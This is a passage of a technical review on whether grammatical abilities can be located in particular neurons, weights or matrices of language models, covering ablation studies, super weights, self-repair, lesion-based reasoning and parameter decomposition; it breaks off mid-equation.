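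The search selected one neuron, in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers, for 100% of the pairings with "these" or "those". It selected another, in the eleventh layer, for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of the pairings with "that" (the paper's appendix gives 88% and 81%). It never selected the first neuron for singular pairings or the second for plural ones.

The search also found a third neuron for about 90% of the singular pairings, but the researchers excluded it because it also responded strongly in 3% of the pairings with "these". When BERT had to choose the noun instead of the determiner ("that grocery store" or "that grocery stores"), the same search found more than 20 neurons each for singular and plural. The two neurons therefore seem to be specific to choosing the determiner, which is only one part of number agreement.

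Niu and colleagues then set the plural neuron to zero and measured the probabilities of other words that can precede a noun. Every plural word became less probable, including "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used in the search. Most singular words became more probable. Setting the singular neuron to zero had a weaker and mostly opposite effect.

But the plural neuron also affected "scattered", which usually precedes plural nouns, although it can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". "Any", "all" and "unified" showed a similar, smaller bias. The neuron seems to respond to which words tend to occur together, and that only partly matches the grammatical rule.

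These shifts in probability rarely changed BERT's choice. If "those" has a probability of 0.30 and "that" has 0.01, halving the first and doubling the second gives 0.15 and 0.02, so "those" is still more likely. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the original sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on versions with irregular nouns or an adjective before the noun. The neurons influence the choice, but the rest of the model is usually enough to make the right one.

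The researchers also asked whether neurons for grammar differ from neurons for facts. For each prompt, they listed the scores of all the neurons and scaled the list to length one. They placed the $n$ lists side by side in a matrix, found its largest singular value $\sigma_1$, and computed

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}.$$

$R^2$ is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the two lists $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, $\sigma_1^2$ is 1.6, so $R^2$ is 0.6. In BERT, the sets of determiner sentences scored between 0.55 and 0.67, within the range for different types of fact (0.21 to 0.87). The neurons for determiners and for facts were both mostly in the top layers.

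Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts. The similarity between the neurons found for each is weak evidence for this, because a search that scores neurons only at the blank tends to find neurons in late layers that promote particular words, for whatever reason. The result does undermine the label "knowledge neuron", because the same procedure finds equally convincing neurons for a task that involves no facts.

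### A verb edit that applies to one subject

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would continue the prompt "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also continued "The authors near the dancers" with "is", but it still continued "The pilots near the dancers" with "are".

ROME's formula allows for this result, since the key for "the pilots" is evidently too different from the key for "the authors". If the aim had been to change one phrase, leaving "the pilots" unaffected would count as good specificity. So the experiment shows that an edit can make a model produce an ungrammatical verb without changing whatever makes other verbs agree, but it does not show that MLPs lack a general rule of agreement.

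The same limitation appeared in two tests on facts. In the synonym test, the researchers changed a person's field of work, for example moving Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether "linguist" became more probable than "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a". The test had 568 such cases. In the symmetry test, they made Rome the capital of Canada, for example, and checked whether "Canada" became more probable than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". They ran this test on 703 edits, and on 234 more in the opposite direction.

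The edits succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, but scores on both new tests were much lower. The synonym test is more informative because anyone who works in linguistics is a linguist. The symmetry test requires slightly more than the edit implies, since a city could in principle be the capital of two countries.

### Weights that barely change in further training

Other work looks for weights that support language as a whole. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, reasoned that a model learns the basic rules of language in its original training, so the weights that encode them should hardly change when it trains on more text. They trained copies of LLaMA-2 on 100,000 text samples in each of six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. About 1% of the weights changed by no more than 3% of their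 original value in all six languages. They proposed that these weights form a core region for language.

To test this, they disturbed the weights that had changed least and measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. For comparison, they did the same to the weights that had changed most and to a random selection. The stable weights clustered in certain rows and columns, so in a further experiment they disturbed only a few rows or columns of the attention and down-projection matrices.

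| Part of LLaMA-2 7B disturbed | Least-changed weights | Most-changed weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all weights | 71,138 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 5% of all weights | 218,519 | 28.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 row or column | 15.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 rows or columns | 64,181 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The damage extended to all 30 languages they tested. With 3% of the weights disturbed, perplexity on English text rose from 8.4 to 25,308.

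These weights are clearly necessary for the model to work, but the experiment gives little reason to connect them with grammar. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged model's perplexity of 71,138 is worse than chance, which means it was confidently wrong, and such a model would fail any test, not just a test of grammar. Because the researchers measured change as a percentage of a weight's original value, their selection probably favours large weights, and disturbing large weights tends to do more harm whatever their function. Zhao and colleagues produced a similar collapse in the 13-billion-weight model by resetting a single normalisation weight.

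Another of their comparisons suggests what the region does. In the 13-billion-weight model, they disturbed five rows or columns of the attention matrices. Perplexity rose only to 7.5 when these belonged to particular attention heads, but to 5,284 when they belonged to particular positions in the residual stream. Those positions may be part of the machinery that all of the model's abilities share, since every layer reads from and writes to them.

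### Damage that leaves other abilities mostly intact

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, compared damage to grammar with damage to other abilities. They studied what happens in a neuron just before its activation function. The older MLP design turns negative inputs into zero, but models such as Llama use a smoother function, SiLU:

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

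An input of −1 gives about −0.27 and an input of −5 gives about −0.03, so a neuron can still distinguish two negative inputs.

The researchers looked for neurons whose inputs to this function had a distribution far from a bell curve. They call them Wasserstein neurons, after the measure of distance they used. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they took the 1% of neurons furthest from a bell curve and replaced every negative input with zero. Accuracy on BLiMP and on another set of minimal pairs fell sharply. The same change to a random 1% of neurons had little effect.

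That comparison does not rule out general damage, because changing the unusual neurons also raised perplexity more than changing random ones did. To control for this, Kong and colleagues blocked negative inputs in more and more neurons, starting with those closest to a bell curve, until perplexity had risen as much as it did when they changed the unusual neurons. This took about 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen, but grammar scores stayed largely intact.

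On eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning, the pattern in Llama reversed. Blocking the 40% of ordinary neurons raised the average error rate by about 11 percentage points, while blocking the 1% of unusual neurons raised it by about 4. Only on TruthfulQA did the unusual neurons matter more. A word-by-word analysis also suggested that the unusual neurons matter mainly for grammar. Compared with the control, they mattered most for predicting determiners, auxiliary verbs and punctuation, but they mattered no more than the control for nouns and ordinary verbs.

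This is much better evidence of a specific role than a collapse in perplexity. If grammar tests were just more fragile, the control should have damaged them too. The researchers also chose the neurons without reference to grammar, using the shape of a distribution on ordinary text. The separation is still only partial, because a 4-point loss elsewhere is substantial. An engineer could not copy the intervention by editing the gate matrix, because setting a neuron's row to zero would also remove its positive responses.

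### Rules about structure and rules about position

The rules of human grammars depend on how words group into phrases. No known language has a rule that depends only on counting words, such as "put the negation after the fourth word". In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) asked whether models use different components for the two kinds of rule.

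The experiments used nine hierarchical grammars, which follow the structure of English, Italian or Japanese, and nine linear ones, which use the same words but have rules based on word position. "A woman reads a chapter" follows a hierarchical grammar, while "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" follows a linear one that puts "doesn't" in fifth place. Each grammar had 1,106 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. Six models received ten labelled examples and then classified a new sentence as correct or incorrect. Llama 3.1 70B was right 96% to 98% of the time on the English hierarchical grammars and 61% to 81% of the time on the linear ones.

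The researchers used a gradient estimate to find the components that most affected the answer. Each component was one number in the output of an attention block or an MLP, corresponding to one row of the matrix that writes to the residual stream. They collected the top 1% of components for each hierarchical grammar and replaced their activations with averages. For comparison, they did the same with random components and with an equal number of components for linear grammars.

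In all three languages, ablating the hierarchical components lowered accuracy on hierarchical grammars more than ablating the linear components did. On linear grammars, the effects of the two ablations did not differ significantly in English ($p = 0.73$), Italian ($p = 0.33$) or Japanese ($p = 0.06$). The experiment therefore separates the two sets of components in only one direction, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model did not show the selective pattern at all.

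Familiarity could explain even the one-way result, because models have read many hierarchical sentences and hardly any linear ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore replaced the content words with invented ones, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". Ablating the hierarchical components found with real English still hurt hierarchical judgements more than ablating the linear components did, so they don't depend on familiar vocabulary.

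The components classified as sensitive to hierarchical structure may depend on a simpler cue. The researchers made every incorrect hierarchical sentence by swapping the last two words, which gives "a woman reads chapter a" in English and "a wug ungos snorfle the" in the invented version. A component that detects "a" or "the" at the end of a sentence would help recognize all of these as incorrect. It would respond to the position of a word, but the researchers would classify it as sensitive to hierarchical structure.

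### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Linguists group several phenomena under agreement. Verbs agree with their subjects ("the dogs bark"), determiners with their nouns ("these dogs") and pronouns with the words they refer to ("the girls saw themselves"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use the same units, or positions in the residual stream, for these phenomena. For each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, they compared activations at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most in size.

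Selecting units separately from two halves of the sentences for one phenomenon gave sets that overlapped by 63% to 95%, averaged over seven models, compared with about 1% by chance. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.7 in Mistral 7B, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B, less than the average for random units. Phenomena with greater overlap did not show larger drops, so a unit that reliably responds to an error may do little to help the model avoid it.

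Units for one kind of agreement overlapped with units for the other kinds by 15% to 23%, but with units for unrelated phenomena by only 6% to 8%. In most other linguistic categories, such as quantifiers, the phenomena shared few units. No unit ranked in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which counts against a general grammar module made of such units.

Some of the overlap may reflect a general response to surprising words. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs to change a sentence's meaning while keeping it grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, close to the 15% at the low end of the range for different kinds of agreement. The researchers did not test how much the shared units contribute to each kind of agreement. The results also do not identify a matrix to edit, because every layer writes to these units.

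### Weights for one language and weights for all

If each language's grammar were in separate units, an engineer could change one language without affecting the others. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared agreement units across languages in Gemma, a multilingual model. On average, the units for Russian overlapped with those for English by 10%, and the units for Chinese overlapped with those for English by 2%. Both figures are well below the overlap within a language, so many agreement units are language-specific.

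A comparison of 90 languages, limited to subject–verb agreement, found that the overlap in units between two languages ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among 57 languages with full grammatical descriptions, those with more similar grammar shared more units. These figures measure only overlap, so they don't show whether switching off the Russian units would leave English agreement intact.

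Zhao and colleagues changed weights in LLaMA and then tested the model in two languages. They disturbed the 1% of weights that had changed least and trained the damaged model on Chinese text. In one version, they froze the disturbed weights so that training could change only the others.

| State of the model | Perplexity on Chinese | Perplexity on English |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the damage | 73,408 | 31,760 |
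| Damaged weights frozen, 50,000 Chinese samples | 7.2 | 1,276 |
| Damaged weights free to change, 2,000 Chinese samples | 6.3 | 13.9 |

With the damaged weights frozen, the model regained its ability in Chinese but not in English. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the region holds rules common to all languages, and that without it the model had to learn a substitute suited only to Chinese.

The last row suggests another explanation. The model's English recovered almost completely after training on 2,000 samples of Chinese, which could not have taught it English. Its knowledge of English must have survived in the undamaged weights, and the damage must have blocked its use. On this reading, the disturbed weights do something that every language requires, but the words and rules of English are stored elsewhere. The frozen version also shows that an edit can have a language-specific effect without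 changing any language-specific weights.

### Setting the matrices of two attention heads to zero

Most of these experiments changed activations, but Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, edited weight matrices. They used Pythia-14M, a model with only 14 million weights. The model had to work out the sense of an ambiguous word from the word before it, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The task tests meaning, but it also requires the model to connect a noun with its modifier, which is a grammatical relation.

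They found two heads in the third layer whose attention to the modifier grew during training as the model improved at the task. They then set these heads' query and key matrices to zero, so the heads could no longer attend to words based on their content. As a control, they did the same to two other heads in the layer.

They measured performance by how well the distances between the model's vectors for "lamb" in different sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The intact model explained 15% of the variation in the ratings. Averaged over training, editing the two heads removed about a fifth more of the model's performance than editing the control heads did. Replacing the matrices with their values from the start of training, instead of zeros, removed about a third more. The measured importance of a matrix therefore depends on what replaces it, as it does when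 researchers ablate activations.

In a further test, Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads then attended mainly to "of", so it had just been attending to the previous word. The other head still attended to "friendly". When a verb supplied the clue, as in "He swung the bat", heads in another layer, rather than these two, attended to the verb.

The result did not carry over well to a larger model. In Pythia-410M, the researchers found heads that attended to the relevant word across all these variations, and edited six of them. The effect was about 30 times smaller than in the 14-million-weight model, and it disappeared in the layer whose vectors best matched human ratings. Pythia-410M has 16 times as many heads, and others may do the same job. Similarly, Niu and colleagues found that switching off agreement neurons had a weaker effect in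 LLaMA-2 7B than in GPT-2.

### Disagreement over layers and components

The studies place grammar in different parts of the network. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied sentence transformations such as turning "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist". In Llama 3 8B, they switched off attention heads and MLPs one at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. MLPs accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

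| Study and model | Evidence | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, BERT (12 layers) | Gradient scores at the blank | MLP neurons in the top layers |
| Niu and colleagues, GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Causal tracing of subject–verb agreement | MLPs in layers 30 to 35, attention near layer 25 |
| Kong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Errors after blocking negative inputs in four layers at a time | MLP neurons in the earliest layers |
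| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Ablation, and the answer's probability after each layer | The last third of the network |

The results that conflict most are those of Kong et al. and Chen et al., whose models have the same architecture. Kong et al. found that damaging the first four layers alone raised errors on words like "ever" by 20 percentage points. "Ever" is fine in "Nobody has ever been to Paris" but wrong in "John has ever been to Paris". Damaging later layers had much less effect. Chen et al. found that the correct token had almost no probability before layer 20.

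Both results could be true. Damage to an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so early layers will often look important in this kind of test. Measuring a token's probability after each layer shows where the model's prediction forms, which may be many layers after the subject is represented as plural. Early layers could mark words as singular or plural while late layers select the matching form. To test this, researchers would need to apply both methods to the same sentences in the same model. The evidence for late layers is also weaker than it sounds, because the last third of the network accounted for 38% of the total effect, only slightly more than an equal share.

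The split between MLPs and attention needs similar care. MLPs hold about 80% of the weights in the layers of Llama 3 8B, so if their share is 65%, attention contributes more per weight. Switching off heads one at a time can also underestimate attention's contribution if other heads compensate. MLPs cannot handle agreement by themselves, because a verb's form can depend on a noun several words earlier, as in "The authors near the taxi drivers are".

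Nearly all of these experiments damage a grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues also tried to add one, using LoRA to change 0.52% of the weights in Llama 3 8B. The trained model got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right. It got 82.7% of the two-step transformations it had practised right, provided it worked through the intermediate sentence. Even with the intermediate sentence, it got only 4.9% right when it had to combine familiar transformations in a new way.

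## What would show that a matrix is responsible for a capacity

Most of the grammar experiments damaged part of a model and measured how much an ability suffered. This harm doesn't prove that the damaged part is responsible for the ability. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, setting a single entry in the second layer's down-projection matrix to zero raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model continues "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and then repeats itself. But it is implausible that just one of the model's roughly one billion weights holds its entire command of language.

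### The super weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that many open models depend heavily on a few individual weights, which they called super weights. Most of the models had three or fewer, and none had more than six. All were in down-projection matrices, mostly in early layers. In Llama-7B, setting the super weight to zero cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, while setting 7,000 other very large weights to zero lowered it only to 69.2%.

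A super weight connects one neuron to one position in the residual stream. If the neuron has an activation of 100 and the weight is 3, the neuron adds 300 at that position, while a typical neuron might add less than 1. Later layers mostly leave this value in place. Yu and colleagues found the value at the same position and with the same size whatever the prompt. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues describe such values as bias terms, constants that the model adds regardless of its input, and report that attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them.

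A value that is the same for every prompt carries no information about whether a subject is plural or which country Tokyo is in. Removing it still does harm because later layers rely on it, and this often happens with zero ablation. Removing the "core linguistic region" that Zhao and colleagues identified may do harm for the same reason.

The large activation explains only part of the super weight's effect. When Yu and colleagues kept the weight at zero but restored the activation, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy. Removing the weight also made common words and punctuation more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

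An independent researcher later tried to repair the damaged OLMo-1B on a laptop. The researcher trained only one row of the matrix, the row that holds the weights from every neuron in the layer to the affected position, and froze the rest of the model. After 400 training steps on the intact model's predictions, perplexity had fallen to 25.2. This recovered about 93% of the average log-probability that the model had lost.

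The training spread the correction over tens of entries rather than just restoring the missing number, and keeping only the 16 largest made the model much worse. Other neurons can therefore supply most of what the model needs at that position. The experiment does not show whether other positions could serve the same purpose, because the training could change only that row.

The researcher also found that predictions had changed most for terms such as "American lobster", "North Sea" and "crab", and tentatively suggested that the weight serves marine concepts. A simpler explanation is that the small sample of Wikipedia text included an article about lobsters. When damage affects everything, which predictions change most may depend more on the test text than on the function of the damaged part.

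An indispensable weight may still be a poor place to make changes. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested training only a model's super weights, which failed, as the title indicates.

### Standards from the study of brain damage

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem when they infer what brain regions do from the abilities patients lose after an injury. They look for a dissociation, in which damage to one region disrupts one ability and spares another. For example, some people with damage to language areas have severe difficulty with language but can still do arithmetic.

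A single dissociation can arise without any specialised region. Suppose two tasks draw on the same general resource, and task X needs 80% of it while task Y needs 40%. An injury that leaves 60% of the resource makes X impossible and spares Y.

Researchers prefer a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. One injury disrupts capacity X and spares capacity Y, and a second injury, in a different place, disrupts Y and spares X. Loss of a shared resource that X needs more of than Y cannot explain the second result, because an injury severe enough to stop Y would stop X too. By this standard, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues showed only a single dissociation in their experiments on hierarchical and linear grammars.

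The comparison also needs a fair control, with as many neurons as the group under test, because switching off 1,000 neurons will usually do more harm than switching off 10. The control neurons should be about as active, too. If one group has an average activation of 5 and the other 0.1, setting both to zero changes the first 50 times as much. Kong and colleagues used a stricter control by blocking ordinary neurons until perplexity had risen by the same amount.

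### Lesions of a microprocessor

Even a double dissociation can mislead, as a study of a machine that engineers fully understand shows. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family behind the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They disabled each of the simulation's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

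Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would form a double dissociation between the games.

But none of the processor's transistors is dedicated to Donkey Kong. They carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games happen to use different combinations of them. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would extend to other games. A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different parts, but not that either part is dedicated to its task.

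Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, instead of running a whole game. For language models, this is a reason to use narrow tests with minimal pairs rather than broad benchmarks. The size of the part removed also matters. They accept that removing the whole graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, although they would not call that understanding.

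*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a parable. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with display faults have a damaged video card. This shows that a display needs a video card, but not how the card produces a picture. An engineer could replace a broken card knowing only this, but would need to know much more to change what the card does.

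### When other parts compensate

Damaging part of a model can also have too little effect to show how important that part is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in two ways as a language model with 7 billion weights completed factual statements. The direct measure is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The ablation measure is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt.

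The researchers expected ablation to have the larger effect, since it should also disrupt later layers that use the output, but it had the smaller effect for most prompts and layers. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model's developers had not used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, so the model had not been trained to work with missing parts.

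Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was rarely complete. The amount of self-repair for a single head varied widely from one token to the next, and removing the head sometimes improved the prediction.

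Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head or MLP. Before a model scores possible next words, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the score grow slightly. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. If rescaling enlarges the remainder by 2%, the new score is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

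They doubted that the rest had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these core neurons by degrees and measured how much later units contributed to the correct verdict. Most of the contributions followed a straight line:

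$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. A unit with $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -2$ contributes −1.5 in the intact model, working against the correct verdict, and 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$. The unit follows the same rule throughout, and the ablation only removes the signal it was opposing. But an ordinary ablation experiment would show a rise of 2, and the unit would look like a backup that had switched on.

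Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons. The researchers chose units whose output vectors favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so opposition may be less common among other units. They also tested only one task in these four models, although they found the same pattern in seven attention heads of GPT-2 Small on the "Mary and John" task.

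On either account, ablating an important part can cause only a small drop, so it is better to also measure the part's direct contribution and to ablate it together with its suspected substitutes. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a part that seems to take over may normally work against the answer, so it would be a mistake to credit it with the same function.

### One name for several things

Naming a matrix after a capacity assumes that the capacity is one thing inside the model, which a benchmark category doesn't guarantee. BLiMP groups its 67 grammatical phenomena into 12 categories taken from linguistic theory, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked whether models group them the same way. Phenomena within the determiner–noun agreement category shared 69% of their most responsive units on average. Phenomena within the quantifier and irregular-form categories shared hardly any, although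 each phenomenon had its own consistent set.

A score for "quantifiers" averages over several mechanisms. If damaging one part of the model halves accuracy on a single phenomenon in the category and leaves the others alone, the average still falls, and that part may seem responsible for the whole category.

A part can also serve several capacities. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found one unit in Gemma that was among the most responsive 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena. A researcher who tested only subject–verb agreement, one of the 52, could have concluded that the unit was specific to agreement. The problem is worse for a whole matrix, which has thousands of columns, because superposition can give even one column several uses.

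### The case for language-selective units

Some researchers have nevertheless found good evidence of specialised parts. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. A model like Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions in the stream, which gives 131,072 units. They selected the 1% of units that most reliably responded more strongly to sentences than to non-words.

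Zeroing the units the researchers had selected severely impaired the models' language. Mistral-7B then continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the researchers zeroed the same number of random units. Across ten models, zeroing the selected 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while zeroing random units had little effect. The researchers had selected the units using material that was not in the benchmarks, so they could not have just picked whichever units helped on those tests.

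The random units matched the selected ones in number but not in activity, and the experiment did not show that other abilities survived. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the brain's separation between language and reasoning is not evident in their models. Their experiment is strong evidence that the selected units matter, but it doesn't show whether only language depends on them or every ability does, because a model that cannot understand its input fails every task given in words.

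The method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning or for social understanding in only a few models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including five that also process images, in a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. Zeroing the selected units did no more harm than zeroing random ones. On a mathematics test, zeroing the least active units did the most harm. On questions about people's beliefs, zeroing the units selected for mathematics did more harm than zeroing those selected for reasoning about beliefs.

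These results show that a unit can respond strongly to a type of text without contributing much to the task. They do not refute the finding about language, which Jamaa and colleagues did not retest. Their materials were also narrow, with only 10 stories about false beliefs and 10 about outdated photographs.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence. They studied six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference in answers, rather than measuring how strongly it responded, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

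The table shows the average loss of accuracy on one task when the activations of neurons from a different task are replaced with their values from the other prompt in the pair.

| Neurons replaced | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

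This is a double dissociation, and each group serves as a control of equal size for the others. Swapping activations between prompts could have exaggerated the separation. "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" have the same grammar, so swapping the activations of a neuron that tracks grammar would hardly change anything. But Han and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the activations with averages or zeros. After they disabled language neurons, the models mostly still reasoned correctly but made grammatical errors.

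The two studies of language seem to conflict, perhaps because "language" refers to a different capacity in each. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, where a model chooses between forms such as "boy" and "boys". The units that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed probably include many that a model needs to read the prompt at all.

### A test for claims of responsibility

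A claim that part of a model is responsible for a capacity should name both precisely and stand up to the questions below. The questions don't include whether an edit succeeded, because Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits at random heads could work just as well. The second column applies these questions to the claim that Han and colleagues' language neurons are responsible for grammar.

| Question | Evidence for the language neurons |
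|---|---|
| Does damage to the part harm the capacity more than damage to equally large and active parts does? | Mostly yes. The other groups are equal in size and affect their own tasks, but the researchers did not match them for activity. |
| Does it spare other abilities, and does damage elsewhere have the opposite effect? | Yes, in all six models. |
| Does the result hold for other kinds of ablation and varied tests of the capacity? | Yes for ablation. The tests are less varied, since three of the eight language tasks concern determiners and nouns. |
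| Could compensation hide a role in other abilities? | Possibly. The small losses on reasoning tasks do not rule it out. |
| Do researchers know what the part computes, well enough to predict the effect of a new intervention? | Only in outline. They can predict grammatical errors, but not which neuron will cause which error. |

The evidence supports the claim that these neurons are selectively important for choosing grammatical forms, but it would not support the same claim about a whole matrix. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four kinds of task concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so a single down-projection matrix there contains columns for grammar alongside columns for arithmetic and social reasoning. An engineer who wanted to change the model's grammar would have to edit only particular columns of the matrix.

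## Splitting matrices into smaller parts and editing those

Editing a neuron's column can have side effects because of superposition, the packing of more features into a model than it has neurons or dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a model can fit in three features by placing them 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

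When only feature 1 is active, the stream's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If each direction has a neuron that turns negative inputs into zero, only the neuron for feature 1 responds. When features 1 and 2 are both active, they interfere, and each one's neuron receives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well when few features are active at once.

All three features use the first number of this stream, so a weight that multiplies that number affects computations about all three. A whole matrix affects far more computations. A single computation can also be spread across many matrices, as causal tracing suggested for facts in GPT-2 XL.

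### Writing a matrix as a sum of subcomponents

Parameter decomposition looks for better units by splitting the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a version called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. Earlier versions had handled toy models and parts of larger ones. VPD writes each weight matrix as

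$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, which the researchers call a subcomponent. It multiplies the write direction $u_c$ by the dot product of its input with the read direction $v_c$. A column of the down-projection matrix is the special case in which $v_c$ picks out a single neuron. The matrix $\Delta$ is the remainder that the subcomponents do not reproduce.

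Unlike singular value decomposition, VPD does not require perpendicular directions, so it can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. This allows it to represent computations on features in superposition.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. VPD chooses among them by asking which subcomponents the model can do without on a given token. A model does not need its knowledge of French cities to continue a sentence about the colour of the sky, so the weights holding that knowledge should be removable there. A helper network, trained at the same time, reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent $c$ at each token $t$ a causal importance $g_{c,t}$, from 0 (the model does not need it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). VPD then replaces $W$ at that token with

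$$W'_t = \sum_c m_{c,t}\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad m_{c,t} = g_{c,t} + (1 - g_{c,t})\, r_{c,t}, \qquad 0 \le r_{c,t} \le 1 .$$

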